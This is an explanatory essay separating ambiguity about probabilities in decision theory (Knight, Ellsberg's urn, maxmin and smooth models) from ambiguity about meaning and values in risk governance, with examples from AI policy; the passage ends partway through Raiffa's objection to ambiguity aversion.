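# Ambiguity in Decision Theory and Ambiguity in Risk Governance

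## Two meanings of "ambiguity" in arguments about risk

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, a choice is ambiguous when the probabilities of its outcomes are unknown or imprecise. In risk governance, which concerns how institutions handle hazards such as nuclear waste, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence, a risk is ambiguous when people interpret the same evidence differently or disagree about what harm is tolerable. Both literatures bear on AI policy, and writers in both usually don't specify which meaning they intend. An official who hears that the risks of a new AI model are "highly ambiguous" may therefore not know whether the probability of an accident is unknown, or whether people agree on the probability but disagree about whether it is acceptable. The terms *ambiguity about probabilities* and *ambiguity about meaning and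 values* distinguish the two.

### The parts of a decision

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, states of the world and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces these with a walker who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. Her options are to take it or leave it at home. The states are the conditions outside her control that affect the result, in this case rain or no rain. Each option leads to an outcome in each state, and she ends up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry and free. For the theory to recommend an option, each state also needs a probability and each outcome needs a value, called a utility. Utility need not be monetary or selfish, since a person may assign a high utility to a stranger's safety.

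The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here A is the option, o is each possible outcome in turn, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the person chooses A, and U(o) is its value. Under the theory, the person should choose the option with the highest sum. The encyclopedia entry works through the umbrella case twice, with the same 0.6 probability of rain but two different scales of value.

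| Scale of value | Option | Value if it rains (0.6) | Value if it stays dry (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First | Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second | Take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | Leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both scales put "dry and free" at the top and "wet" at the bottom, but they lead to opposite advice. The entry uses the pair to show that ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough to determine a choice. Suppose the scales belong to two walkers who accept the same forecast. The second minds carrying an umbrella more, relative to getting soaked, so she leaves it at home while the first takes hers. This is a disagreement about values, and a better forecast would not settle it. A third walker might ask whether a damp collar counts as getting wet. That is a disagreement about meaning, and it comes before any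 value goes into the table.

If the walker keeps the first scale but no longer knows the probability of rain, p, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p). This is higher than the 5 for taking it whenever p is below one half. If a forecaster can say only that p is between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella is anywhere from 3 to 6, compared with a certain 5 for taking it, so the formula doesn't determine which choice is better. The difficulty is entirely in P, because she knows exactly how much she values each outcome.

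The two problems interact. On the second scale, going without the umbrella is better whenever p is below two thirds. So both walkers leave their umbrellas if the probability of rain is under one half, and both take them if it is over two thirds. Their different values lead to different choices only when the probability is between those figures. New evidence can therefore end a practical dispute without changing anyone's values, if it moves the probability out of that range. With a precise forecast of 0.6, the walkers would still disagree about whether to take an umbrella.

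If the walkers must share one decision, somebody also has to decide how to weigh the two people against each other, and neither walker's table shows how to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that where a utility measures one person's preferences, nothing guarantees that a 10 for one person equals a 10 for another. Adding up the walkers' utilities and choosing the option with the larger total is therefore not enough to settle the decision.

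### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Economists and decision theorists use "risk" in a strict sense, for cases where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, as with a fair die. Engineers and the public use the word more loosely, for the chance of something bad. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921, means that one can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Ignorance is worse still, because some of the possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone.

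Ambiguity about probabilities covers both Knightian uncertainty and milder cases where a range is available, like the forecaster's 0.4 to 0.7. The survey entry *Decision Theory* also mentions a mixed case, in which a person can give probabilities for some states but not others. Policymakers are probably in this position most of the time. For example, a developer may have good figures for how often a model gives wrong medical advice but nothing usable on how often someone will use it for sabotage.

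Many decision theorists treat a probability as a degree of belief, so one might object that probabilities are never really missing, because anyone can be pressed for a degree of belief. Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, answers this objection in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). His scheme for sorting kinds of incomplete knowledge has been influential in risk governance. He grants that people can always assign subjective probabilities, but argues that under uncertainty different people can reasonably assign different ones, and no calculation turns these into a single objective figure. This reply seems right, but it does not show that a decision-maker who picks one figure and acts on it makes a mistake. Decision theorists still argue over whether that is a mistake.

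### Many parties, one decision

The umbrella decision concerns one person, but releasing an AI model affects users, competitors, bystanders and the people whose jobs it changes, few of whom have a say in the decision. *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010), a policy brief from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent body based in Switzerland, defines risk governance broadly as identifying, assessing, managing and communicating risks. The definition includes all the actors, rules, conventions and processes that determine how people collect, analyse and communicate information about a risk, and "how and by whom" decisions about managing it are taken. Decision theory leaves out the question of who decides, because it starts with a given chooser who has one set of values.

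Several kinds of decision in AI risk policy fit this description. A developer decides whether to release a finished model, release it with restrictions, or delay it for more tests. Developers and regulators set thresholds in advance, and once a model's measured ability in a dangerous field passes one, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Governments and companies also decide whether to pause training or deployment altogether, and what conditions must be met before work resumes.

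In an AI threshold, the measured ability stands in for the probability of harm, and the level at which the threshold is set reflects how much harm somebody was prepared to accept. A critic who says that the threshold is in the wrong place may mean that the test predicts real harm badly, or that the test is fine but the accepted level of harm is too high. Stirling lists questions that a regulator might ask of a technology, including what would be safest, what would be safe enough, what would be tolerable, and whether a product is merely no worse than the worst current practice. Each question can yield a radically different answer, so two AI thresholds built on the same test could differ solely because the people setting them asked different questions.

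Both kinds of ambiguity can occur in a single case. Suppose a trial finds that conversations with a model shift voters' opinions by four percentage points, and everyone accepts the result. Nobody knows how likely it is that a campaign will use the model on a large scale before the next election, so there is ambiguity about probabilities. One party calls the shift manipulation and another calls it ordinary campaigning, a disagreement that governance writers call interpretative ambiguity. A third party agrees that the shift is harmful but thinks the harm is tolerable in exchange for what the model offers. This kind of dispute is called normative ambiguity. Watching the election would show how widely campaigns used the model, but not whether they had done anything wrong.

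Stirling rests his account on this last feature. He writes that challenges of ambiguity differ from uncertainty because they "apply even after outcomes have already occurred". His example is the controversy over genetically modified organisms. Much of it, he argues, was about what counted as harm rather than how likely an agreed harm was. The parties were variously concerned about damage to human health, ecosystems, indigenous food cultures, rural livelihoods, or the control of intellectual property. A precise probability for one of these harms would not have addressed the concerns of people worried about another.

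### The governance writers and the clash of terms

Stirling's *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* sets out his scheme as a grid. One axis shows whether there is some basis for probabilities, and the other shows whether the outcomes are well or poorly defined.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| Some basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| No basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

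A decision theorist who reads this grid will find that the condition she calls ambiguity, with the outcomes listed and the probabilities missing, carries the label "uncertainty". The square marked "ambiguity" is the one diagonally opposite. In the grid, in other words, ambiguity comes with some basis for probabilities, and in decision theory it is defined by the lack of a firm one. It would be hard to design a vocabulary more likely to mislead people who cross from one field to the other. (The grid is tidier than the world, of course. A case can have disputed outcomes and missing probabilities together, as the election example does, without anyone being ignorant in the strict sense.)

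The governance writers knew of the clash. The council set out its approach in a 2005 white paper, *Risk Governance: Towards an Integrative Approach*, which notes in a footnote that the word has several uses in writing about risk, and that other authors apply it to the inability to estimate probabilities. The white paper uses it to mean differing legitimate interpretations and evaluations of a risk. Its principal author, the German sociologist Ortwin Renn, also knew Stirling's scheme at first hand. In a review of a paper by Stirling on the precautionary principle, Renn endorsed the view that problems of risk and problems of ambiguity or ignorance need different types of science, with classic probabilistic modelling suited to problems of risk. The white paper's choice of word was therefore deliberate, but the word is now used well beyond the white paper, among people who may not have read the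 footnote.

A reader also cannot tell from a paper's subject which meaning is intended. Smith and Stern (2011), a statistician and an economist, refer to "the ambiguity (Knightian uncertainty)" in present-day physical science and economics. Their paper is about climate policy, a topic full of disputes about fairness, but they use the word in its decision-theoretic sense. They add that missing probabilities make an expected utility analysis unworkable but do not rule out rational action.

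The fullest classification of the rival uses comes from engineering. *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, a 2014 conference paper by Johansen and Rausand, describes four families of definition: the governance sense, the probability sense, the dictionary sense of a phrase that can be taken in two ways, and a sense from research on organisations that covers vague or unstable preferences. The paper also quotes two mock theorems by the risk analyst Stanley Kaplan, that half of the world's problems come from people using the same word with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning. "Ambiguity" is an example of both, since it has several meanings and what Ellsberg's followers call "ambiguity" is what Stirling calls "uncertainty".

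Their remedy is a single wider definition, in which ambiguity is the existence of multiple interpretations of the basis, content and implications of risk information. This may suit an engineer who wants a checklist, but it makes matters worse here because it puts disputes over which data a probability should rest on under the same term as disputes over what a result means for the decision. They do usefully point out that a single decision-maker can hold two interpretations at once, so this sort of ambiguity does not require two parties who disagree.

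Conversely, disagreement between parties does not prove that their dispute is about meaning or values. Daniel Ellsberg, known for his thought experiment with urns and unknown probabilities, held that ambiguity depends partly on how unanimous the available information is. If one expert puts the chance of an accident at 1 per cent and another puts it at 20 per cent, their disagreement leaves the person who must decide with ambiguity about probabilities.

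| | Ambiguity about probabilities | Ambiguity about meaning and values |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown or disputed | How likely the outcomes are | What counts as a harm, how bad it is, what is tolerable or fair |
| Who can have it | One person alone, or a group whose experts give different figures | Usually several parties; on Johansen and Rausand's account also one person who sees two readings |
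| What would reduce it | Evidence that narrows the range of probabilities | Agreement on readings and standards; more data only if it changes how people see the matter |

### From one sense to the other

Equivocation is using a word in one sense in an argument's premises and in another in its conclusion. People arguing about AI risk can easily do this with "ambiguity". Someone may note that experts cannot put a probability on a catastrophe, call the risk ambiguous, and conclude that a citizens' panel should settle it, although the panel knows no more about the probability than the experts do. Someone else may call a dispute over whether a model's effects are harmful at all "ambiguity", then apply a rule of caution designed for unknown probabilities. And a person who objects to a release because its benefits and dangers fall on different people may be told that she is showing ambiguity aversion,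 a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, although her objection is not about probabilities.

Any of these conclusions may still be true, and there may be good reasons to convene the panel or to hold the model back. But the arguments lack a premise connecting unknown probabilities to contested values, or the other way round. Using the word "ambiguity" for both hides this gap, so nobody is asked to defend the missing premise. Whether such a premise is available, and what form it would have to take, depends on the details of each kind of ambiguity.

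## Ambiguity as unknown probabilities

Economists argued about unknown probabilities for forty years before Ellsberg applied the word "ambiguity" to them. In 1921 Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book arguing that some uncertainties cannot be quantified.

### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) set out to explain why businesses make profits even though competition should push prices down to cost. A business that knows every possible result of its ventures, and the probability of each, can average its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost. Its competitors can do the same, so no profit results. Profit comes from cases where this calculation is impossible. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot.

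Knight used "measure" to mean working out a probability from symmetry, as with dice, or from past frequencies, as with house fires. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) points out that in other cases he expected people to form an estimate and then treat it like any other probability. "Knightian uncertainty" in the modern sense, where no probabilities are available, is therefore a stronger notion than Knight's own. His line between risk and uncertainty is also hard to draw in practice. Quiggin (2023), in *Seven types of ambiguity*, gives the example of life insurance, which looks like a clear case of measurable risk. But policies can run for decades, and the death rate at each age was falling for most of the industry's history, so insurers were also uncertain about future rates.

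Keynes went further than Knight. He regarded a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion. He thought that only some of these relations have numerical values, that others can only be ranked as higher or lower, and that some pairs cannot be ranked at all. His example, like the encyclopedia's, was a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. He argued that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

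Keynes also distinguished what the evidence implies from how much evidence there is, which he called its weight. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, illustrate the difference with two coins. After thousands of flips, you conclude that one coin is fair. You flip the other coin twice and get one head and one tail. Many people would say that both coins are probably fair, but would rather bet on the one flipped thousands of times. Assigning a probability of one half to each coin does not capture the reason for this preference.

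### Savage's single probability assignment

An obvious reply to Knight and Keynes is that people make decisions anyway, and those decisions may reveal the probabilities they hold. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow presumably thinks rain more likely. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey developed this idea in 1926, and the American statistician Leonard Savage generalized it in 1954. Savage listed postulates about choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximizing expected utility with a single probability assignment.

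Savage meant his postulates as rules for rational people. Moscati and Zappia (2024) explain in *Between Worlds* that he thought the postulates had authority because people accept them on reflection and want to follow them. If he was right, Knight's distinction makes no difference to how a rational person should choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already written in 1951 that it was not clear how much anyone gained from the distinction.

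The most important postulate here is the sure-thing principle, which holds that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Suppose two bets on a horse race both refund the same amount if rain cancels the race. A person who prefers one of the bets should still prefer it whether the refund is 5 dollars or 50. Savage thought hardly any other principle of choice was so readily accepted.

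### Ellsberg's urn

In the late 1950s Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* (Zappia, 2015) quotes his recollection that he spent his time there searching for gambles that would make Knight's distinction visible in people's behaviour. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but the person betting does not know how many of the 60 are black. She bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

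| Choice | Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| One colour | Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Two colours | Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Two colours | Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common answers were to bet on red rather than black, and on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. Both bets are attractive because the number of winning balls is known. Exactly 30 balls win for red, whereas there may be no black balls. Exactly 60 balls win for black or yellow, whereas as few as 30 might win for red or yellow.

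Suppose that the person does have a probability for each colour, and write these as r, b and y. All four bets have the same two prizes, so under expected utility theory she should always choose the bet with the higher probability of winning. Her answers then imply the following:

1. She prefers red to black, so r > b.
2. She prefers black or yellow to red or yellow, so b + y > r + y.
3. Subtracting y from both sides of the second inequality gives b > r, which contradicts the first.

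No values of r, b and y satisfy both inequalities. The argument does not depend on r being one third, or on how much she values 100 dollars, provided she prefers it to nothing. Dislike of risk cannot explain her answers either, because when the only outcomes are 100 dollars and nothing, even a very cautious person does best by choosing the bet more likely to win.

The answers violate the sure-thing principle. Within each choice, the two bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so by the principle yellow should not matter. Without the table's yellow column, the bet on red or yellow is the same as the bet on red, and the bet on black or yellow is the same as the bet on black. She should therefore choose the red side both times or the black side both times. She switches because the prize on yellow changes what she knows about her chances. Adding yellow to black gives her exactly 60 winning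 balls instead of an unknown number, while adding it to red gives her anywhere from 30 to 90 instead of a known 30.

Her answers do not make sense even if she has a private theory about the urn, such as that the experimenter has put in very few black balls. If there are 20 black and 40 yellow balls, red beats black by 30 balls to 20, but red or yellow also beats black or yellow, by 70 to 60. With 40 black and 20 yellow, the bet that includes black is better in both choices, and with 30 of each both choices are ties. Averaging over several possible urns gives the same result, because the average number of black balls is also below, at or above 30. Her answers would make sense if she suspected someone of changing the balls after she had chosen, but then she would be betting against an opponent rather than on the urn as Ellsberg described it.

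Ellsberg put such choices to leading decision theorists. Several of them, including, by Ellsberg's account, Savage himself, violated the principle and stood by their answers after thinking them over.

Ellsberg later discovered that Knight had described a similar case forty years earlier. Knight compared a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls with a man who knows the exact proportion. Knight thought the first man would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Although his name is now attached to unknown probabilities, he thus expected people to behave much as Savage said they should. But most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour rather than one with an unknown proportion, whichever colour they had to back.

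Keynes had noticed that "equal chances" is unclear in an urn like this. It could mean that every possible number of red balls is equally likely, or that each ball separately is as likely to be red as black. On both readings the chance that one draw is red is one half, but the chance that two balls drawn together are both red is one third on the first reading and one quarter on the second. Knowing nothing about the urn therefore does not lead to a unique set of probabilities.

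### What "unanimity" lets in

The people who broke Savage's postulates were reacting to the quality of their information about the likelihoods, which Ellsberg called ambiguity. They told him that their answers depended neither on how much they wanted the prize nor on which colour they thought more likely. Ellsberg wrote that ambiguity depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". It affects a person's confidence in a probability estimate, which can be low even when they estimate that one event is much more likely than another.

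Ambiguity remains despite plentiful information if that information is unreliable, irrelevant or contradictory. Ellsberg expected high ambiguity in the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A single cricket match can involve both known and unknown probabilities. An American who knows nothing about the game could bet comfortably on which side bats first if a coin toss decides it, but might behave quite differently if forced to bet heavily on which side wins.

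Ellsberg did not define "unanimity", but his examples make the meaning fairly clear. He mentions conflicting opinion and evidence, and cases where people's expectations differ widely. Disagreement among experts has therefore been part of the concept from the start. Camerer and Weber also include it and explain it as missing information about whose belief to trust.

Ellsberg's definition is limited, however, to information about how likely events are. If two experts agree on the probability of an outcome but disagree about whether it is bad, their disagreement does not add to ambiguity in his sense. The definition is harder to apply when experts give different probabilities because they have different events in mind. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance that an AI model causes a serious incident within a year at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 20 per cent. If the lower figure covers only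 deaths and the higher one also covers leaks of private data, both could be correct. An official who records "between 1 and 20 per cent" has mistaken a difference in definition for a lack of knowledge. Ellsberg's definition does not prevent this mistake, which could not arise in his urn example because everyone knows what a black ball is.

### Sets of priors

A prior is a probability assignment that a person holds before new evidence arrives. If the evidence does not single out one prior, she can keep all those it leaves open. Ellsberg did this for his urn. The probability of red must be 1/3. The probability of black can be any number from 0 to 2/3, and yellow takes whatever remains. If b stands for the probability of black, the set of priors is:

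(red, black, yellow) = (1/3, b, 2/3 − b), where 0 ≤ b ≤ 2/3

Each value of b gives a probability of winning for each bet, and multiplying by 100 dollars gives the expected winnings.

| Bet | Probability of winning | Range | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | b | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | $66.67 |

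The most common response is to choose the bet with a single known probability each time. As Machina and Siniscalchi note, the midpoint of the range for black is one third, the same as the probability of red, and there is no reason to expect the urn to favour black or yellow.

The table can mislead anyone who reads each range separately. The bets on black and on red or yellow both have wide ranges, but the urn that is worst for one is best for the other. Someone who held both bets on the same draw would be certain to win 100 dollars. Two options together can thus be less ambiguous than either one alone.

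Ellsberg's description of the urn fixes the ends of each range, but evidence from outside a laboratory rarely does. Suppose the person draws two of the 60 black and yellow balls and gets one of each colour. This strictly rules out only the urns with no black balls or no yellow ones. However, an urn with one black ball and 59 yellow would produce such a sample only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 51 per cent for an even split, so she may decide to ignore that possibility. Ellsberg's set contains the distributions that still seem "reasonable" to the person choosing, so its limits are a matter of judgement. A sceptic could fairly ask why choosing two exact endpoints should be easier for her than choosing one exact probability.

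### Knightian uncertainty, Ellsberg's ambiguity and ignorance

Changing what the person knows about the urn shows how these conditions differ.

| Condition | What she knows about the 90 balls | Range for the bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 30 of each colour | 1/3 |
| Ellsberg's ambiguity | 30 red, 60 black or yellow | 0 to 2/3 |
| Knightian uncertainty, in the modern sense | Every ball is red, black or yellow | 0 to 1 |
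| Ignorance | She has not thought of everything the urn may contain | She cannot give one she can rely on |

Ellsberg wrote that the person facing his urn is in a state of neither "risk" nor "ignorance", since she knows enough to rule out, for example, an urn with only black balls. His use of "ignorance" can confuse readers. By "complete ignorance" he meant having no information about which of the listed events is more likely, which is Knightian uncertainty in the table above. He thought this state was rare or nonexistent in practice.

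Ignorance in the sense of unforeseen outcomes is a different problem. If the urn turns out to hold a blue ball, every prior in the set was wrong, because each one divided the whole probability among red, black and yellow. Widening the range for black would not have helped. In 1949 the British economist George Shackle sought a measure of belief that could admit a new possibility without reducing belief in the old ones, which ordinary probabilities do not allow. If four equally good candidates apply for a post, each has a probability of one quarter, and four more equally good applicants reduce this to one eighth. But in either case, nobody would be surprised if any one of them were appointed. Shackle therefore proposed measuring belief in an outcome by how surprised a person would be if it occurred.

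Failing to think of an event is also different from giving it a probability of zero. Quiggin observes that if you offer someone a bet against an event she has never considered, the offer makes her aware of it, and she may well decide that it is possible. His example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Even people who had taken the prospect of one seriously had mostly not thought of lockdowns and border closures until these were about to happen.

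### What the urn leaves undisputed

Ellsberg could isolate unknown probabilities because nothing else about his urn is in doubt. Each outcome is 100 dollars or nothing, everybody prefers the 100 dollars, and only one person is choosing. His account of how people decide also assumes that an observer has already measured their utilities using gambles with known probabilities. Savage's postulates separate beliefs from values in a similar way. One of them requires that a person's preference for staking a prize on one event rather than another does not depend on the size of the prize.

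An orange ball would disrupt this arrangement. A bettor might call it red and a bookmaker yellow, even though both can see it clearly and know exactly how many orange balls there are.

In his doctoral thesis, finished in 1962, Ellsberg criticized Savage for considering only "small worlds", situations where the list of possible states is complete. Moscati and Zappia quote his discussion of military research, where planners were uncertain even about the nation's future objectives, and therefore about how people would judge a programme's results. This partly addresses ambiguity about values, but a planner who does not know what the country's objectives will be is trying to predict them, and may not disagree with anyone about what they should be. Ellsberg did not develop the idea, because he left academic work to become a full-time military analyst.

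### Rival definitions

Decision theorists have never agreed on one definition of ambiguity. In their review, Camerer and Weber describe some writers who deny there is anything to define. For the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's own opinion, so it cannot be unknown to her. Camerer and Weber accept that this may be a reasonable view of how people ought to choose, but it does not explain why so many people prefer to bet on the urn whose contents they know.

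Another approach treats ambiguity as a second-order probability, or a probability of probabilities. The person might regard every value of b from 0 to 2/3 as equally likely. The average is then 1/3, and since expected utility depends only on the average, she should be indifferent between red and black. Ambiguity still exists under this definition, but it doesn't affect her choice. The definition also fits the evidence poorly, because people prefer bets with known second-order probabilities to bets on ambiguous urns, which suggests that they do not see the two as equivalent. A person who cannot state a precise probability may also be unable to state a precise distribution over probabilities.

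Under the definition Camerer and Weber favour, a person faces ambiguity when she is unsure of a probability because she lacks relevant information that "could be known". This covers the hidden contents of the urn, the coin that has been flipped only twice and the experts who contradict each other. The phrase "could be known" is easy to apply to an urn, because someone can tip out the balls and count them, but its meaning is much less clear for an event that has never happened before.

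They also warn against treating "ambiguity about outcomes" as parallel to ambiguity about probabilities. They use the phrase to mean not knowing which outcome will occur, as with any toss of a fair coin. Their use of it does not cover disagreement over how to describe an outcome or how bad it is, and neither do any of the definitions they collect.

Quiggin objects to a different narrowing of the concept. Many decision theorists now define ambiguity by preferences, so that a person faces it when no single probability assignment fits her choices. Quiggin thinks this loses part of Ellsberg's insight, because Ellsberg treated ambiguity as a feature of a person's information. The economist Paul Samuelson, for example, said he obeyed Savage's postulates when betting on the urn. Under the preference definition he faced no ambiguity, although he knew no more about the black balls than anyone else.

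Quiggin returns to the everyday meaning of "ambiguity" to recover what he thinks is missing. In this sense, a statement is ambiguous if people can interpret it in more than one way. Suppose someone has thought of a proposition p but not of a related proposition q. Her p could then mean "p and q" or "p and not q", and different probabilities suit the two readings. As she becomes aware of more propositions, her set of priors shrinks. Quiggin claims that all ambiguity comes from limited awareness of this kind. This seems too strong for Ellsberg's urn, because the person betting can list every possible combination of balls, from 0 black and 60 yellow to 60 black and 0 yellow, but does not know which is the right one.

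The idea works better for contracts. If two parties describe the world in different and incomplete terms, they may disagree after the event about which state has occurred, and so about what the contract requires. To avoid such a dispute, they may choose a simpler contract, such as one with a fixed payment for default, even though it shares the risks less well. The dispute comes close to what governance writers call interpretative ambiguity, since it remains after everyone has seen what happened, but it is still about whether the words of an agreement apply to the facts. Quiggin does not extend his account to parties who agree on the words and the facts but differ over how much harm is acceptable.

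## Aversion to unknown probabilities and whether it is rational

Suppose two people agree that Ellsberg's urn may hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. One will pay almost nothing for a bet on black, while the other will pay nearly as much as for a bet on red. They have the same information and the same set of priors, so they must differ in how much they dislike unknown probabilities. If someone who had filled the urn told the first person that it held between 29 and 31 black balls, she might pay a normal price for the bet on black. She would dislike unknown probabilities as much as before, but the probability of drawing black would now be almost known.

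Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of wide ranges of possible probabilities. This attitude is separate from a person's beliefs, which determine how wide the range is. The distinction matters in practice because evidence can narrow the range but cannot settle how much anyone should mind a wide one. A person who is indifferent between red and black, and between the two-colour bets, is ambiguity neutral, and one who prefers the bets with unknown probabilities is ambiguity seeking.

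### Rules for choosing with a set of priors

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for a person who has a set of priors, C, instead of one. Below, p is one prior in the set and EU_p(A) is the expected utility of option A if p is correct. If winning 100 dollars has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of a bet on the urn is its probability of winning.

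The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989:

V(A) = min EU_p(A), over all p in C

A person who follows the maxmin expected utility rule finds the lowest expected utility of each option across all the priors and chooses the option for which this figure is highest. The worst prior can differ from bet to bet. For black, it is an urn with no black balls, so the bet is worth 0. For red or yellow, it is an urn with 60 black balls, so the bet is worth 1/3. The rule produces the common answers to Ellsberg's questions, but Machina and Siniscalchi note that it also makes a bet on red or yellow worth no more than a bet on red alone, even though the first bet also wins on yellow.

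The weighted version is less gloomy, because it also takes account of the best prior:

V(A) = α × min EU_p(A) + (1 − α) × max EU_p(A)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at 0 the person considers only the best case. If α is 2/3, black is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9.

Machina and Siniscalchi warn against treating α as the attitude and C as the belief, because a person's choices do not reveal the two separately. Someone with an α of 2/3 who allows for 0 to 60 black balls makes the same choices as someone with an α of 1 who allows only for 20 to 40. An observer can't tell whether she is moderately pessimistic and has ruled nothing out, or extremely pessimistic and has ruled out urns with fewer than 20 or more than 40 black balls. Ellsberg's 1961 rule has a similar feature. It averages the expected utility under a person's best estimate with the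 lowest expected utility in her set, and the weight on the best estimate is her confidence in it. If she allows for 0 to 60 black balls, her best estimate is 30 and her confidence is one half, the rule amounts to maxmin expected utility with a range of 15 to 45.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives each prior a weight μ(p) for how likely the person thinks it is:

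V(A) = Σ μ(p) × φ(EU_p(A))

The function φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If its graph is a straight line, she is ambiguity neutral and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If the graph flattens as it rises, as with a square root, a bad prior lowers the total by more than an equally good one raises it, so she prefers options whose expected utility varies little from prior to prior. Borozan, Cannito and Luppi (2022), in *A tale of two ambiguities*, say the model's advantage is that it separates ambiguity, which belongs to a person's beliefs, from her attitude to it, which belongs to her tastes. But the model requires her to supply the weights, which is the familiar difficulty with second-order probabilities.

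The table applies the rules to Ellsberg's bets. For the smooth model, φ is the square root, and the person thinks the urn is equally likely to have no black balls or 60. The figures in that column are V converted back into the known chance of winning that she would find equally good.

| Bet | Range of winning chances | Maxmin expected utility | Weighted, α = 2/3 | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
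| Red | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

All the rules favour red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow. In the smooth model, we can also change her belief without changing her attitude to ambiguity. If she thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the value of the bet on black rises from 0.17 to about 0.29, and that of the bet on red or yellow from 0.62 to about 0.65. She still makes Ellsberg's choices, but she would give up much less to make them.

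### Worst odds and worst outcomes

Maxmin expected utility is easily confused with maximin, an older and much more cautious rule that ranks options by their worst outcome and ignores probabilities. Maximin ranks the four urn bets equally because each can pay nothing.

*Knightian uncertainty*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, gives an example in which maxmin expected utility and maximin recommend different choices. Anabel and Zara are about to play tennis. One of them is good enough to beat the other 99 times in 100, but you don't know which. Someone offers to pay you 100 dollars if Anabel wins, provided you pay 1 dollar if she loses. If Anabel is the weaker player, your expected gain is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1, or one cent, and if she is the stronger player it is far larger. Maxmin expected utility therefore recommends taking the bet, while maximin recommends refusing it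 because you might lose a dollar.

In the last post of the series, also called *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares gives a less comfortable example. You face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average gain $5) | Gain $10 |

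If utility is proportional to money, the lowest expected utility is 3 for drawer A and 2 for drawer B, so the rule recommends drawer A, and you almost certainly lose $1,000. Soares concludes that the rule does not protect people who adopt it to avoid disaster. This is correct, but it counts against a popular misreading of the rule more than against the rule itself. A person who hates losing $1,000 can assign that loss a very low utility, and maxmin expected utility will then recommend drawer B. Someone who maximizes expected dollars would also open drawer A if she were more than five-sixths sure of facing Box 1.

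How much maxmin expected utility differs from maximin depends on which probabilities the person treats as known. In the tennis example, she trusts the figure of 99 in 100. If she trusted no figures, her set of priors would include, for each bad outcome, one that made it certain, and maxmin expected utility would become maximin.

### The case against ambiguity aversion

In 1961, the American decision theorist Howard Raiffa made what became the standard objection to ambiguity aversion. A person who prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow, should presumably prefer a coin flip between the two bets she prefers to a coin flip between the two she rejected. But both coin flips give a one-half chance of 100 dollars whichever ball is drawn, so she cannot sensibly prefer one to the other.

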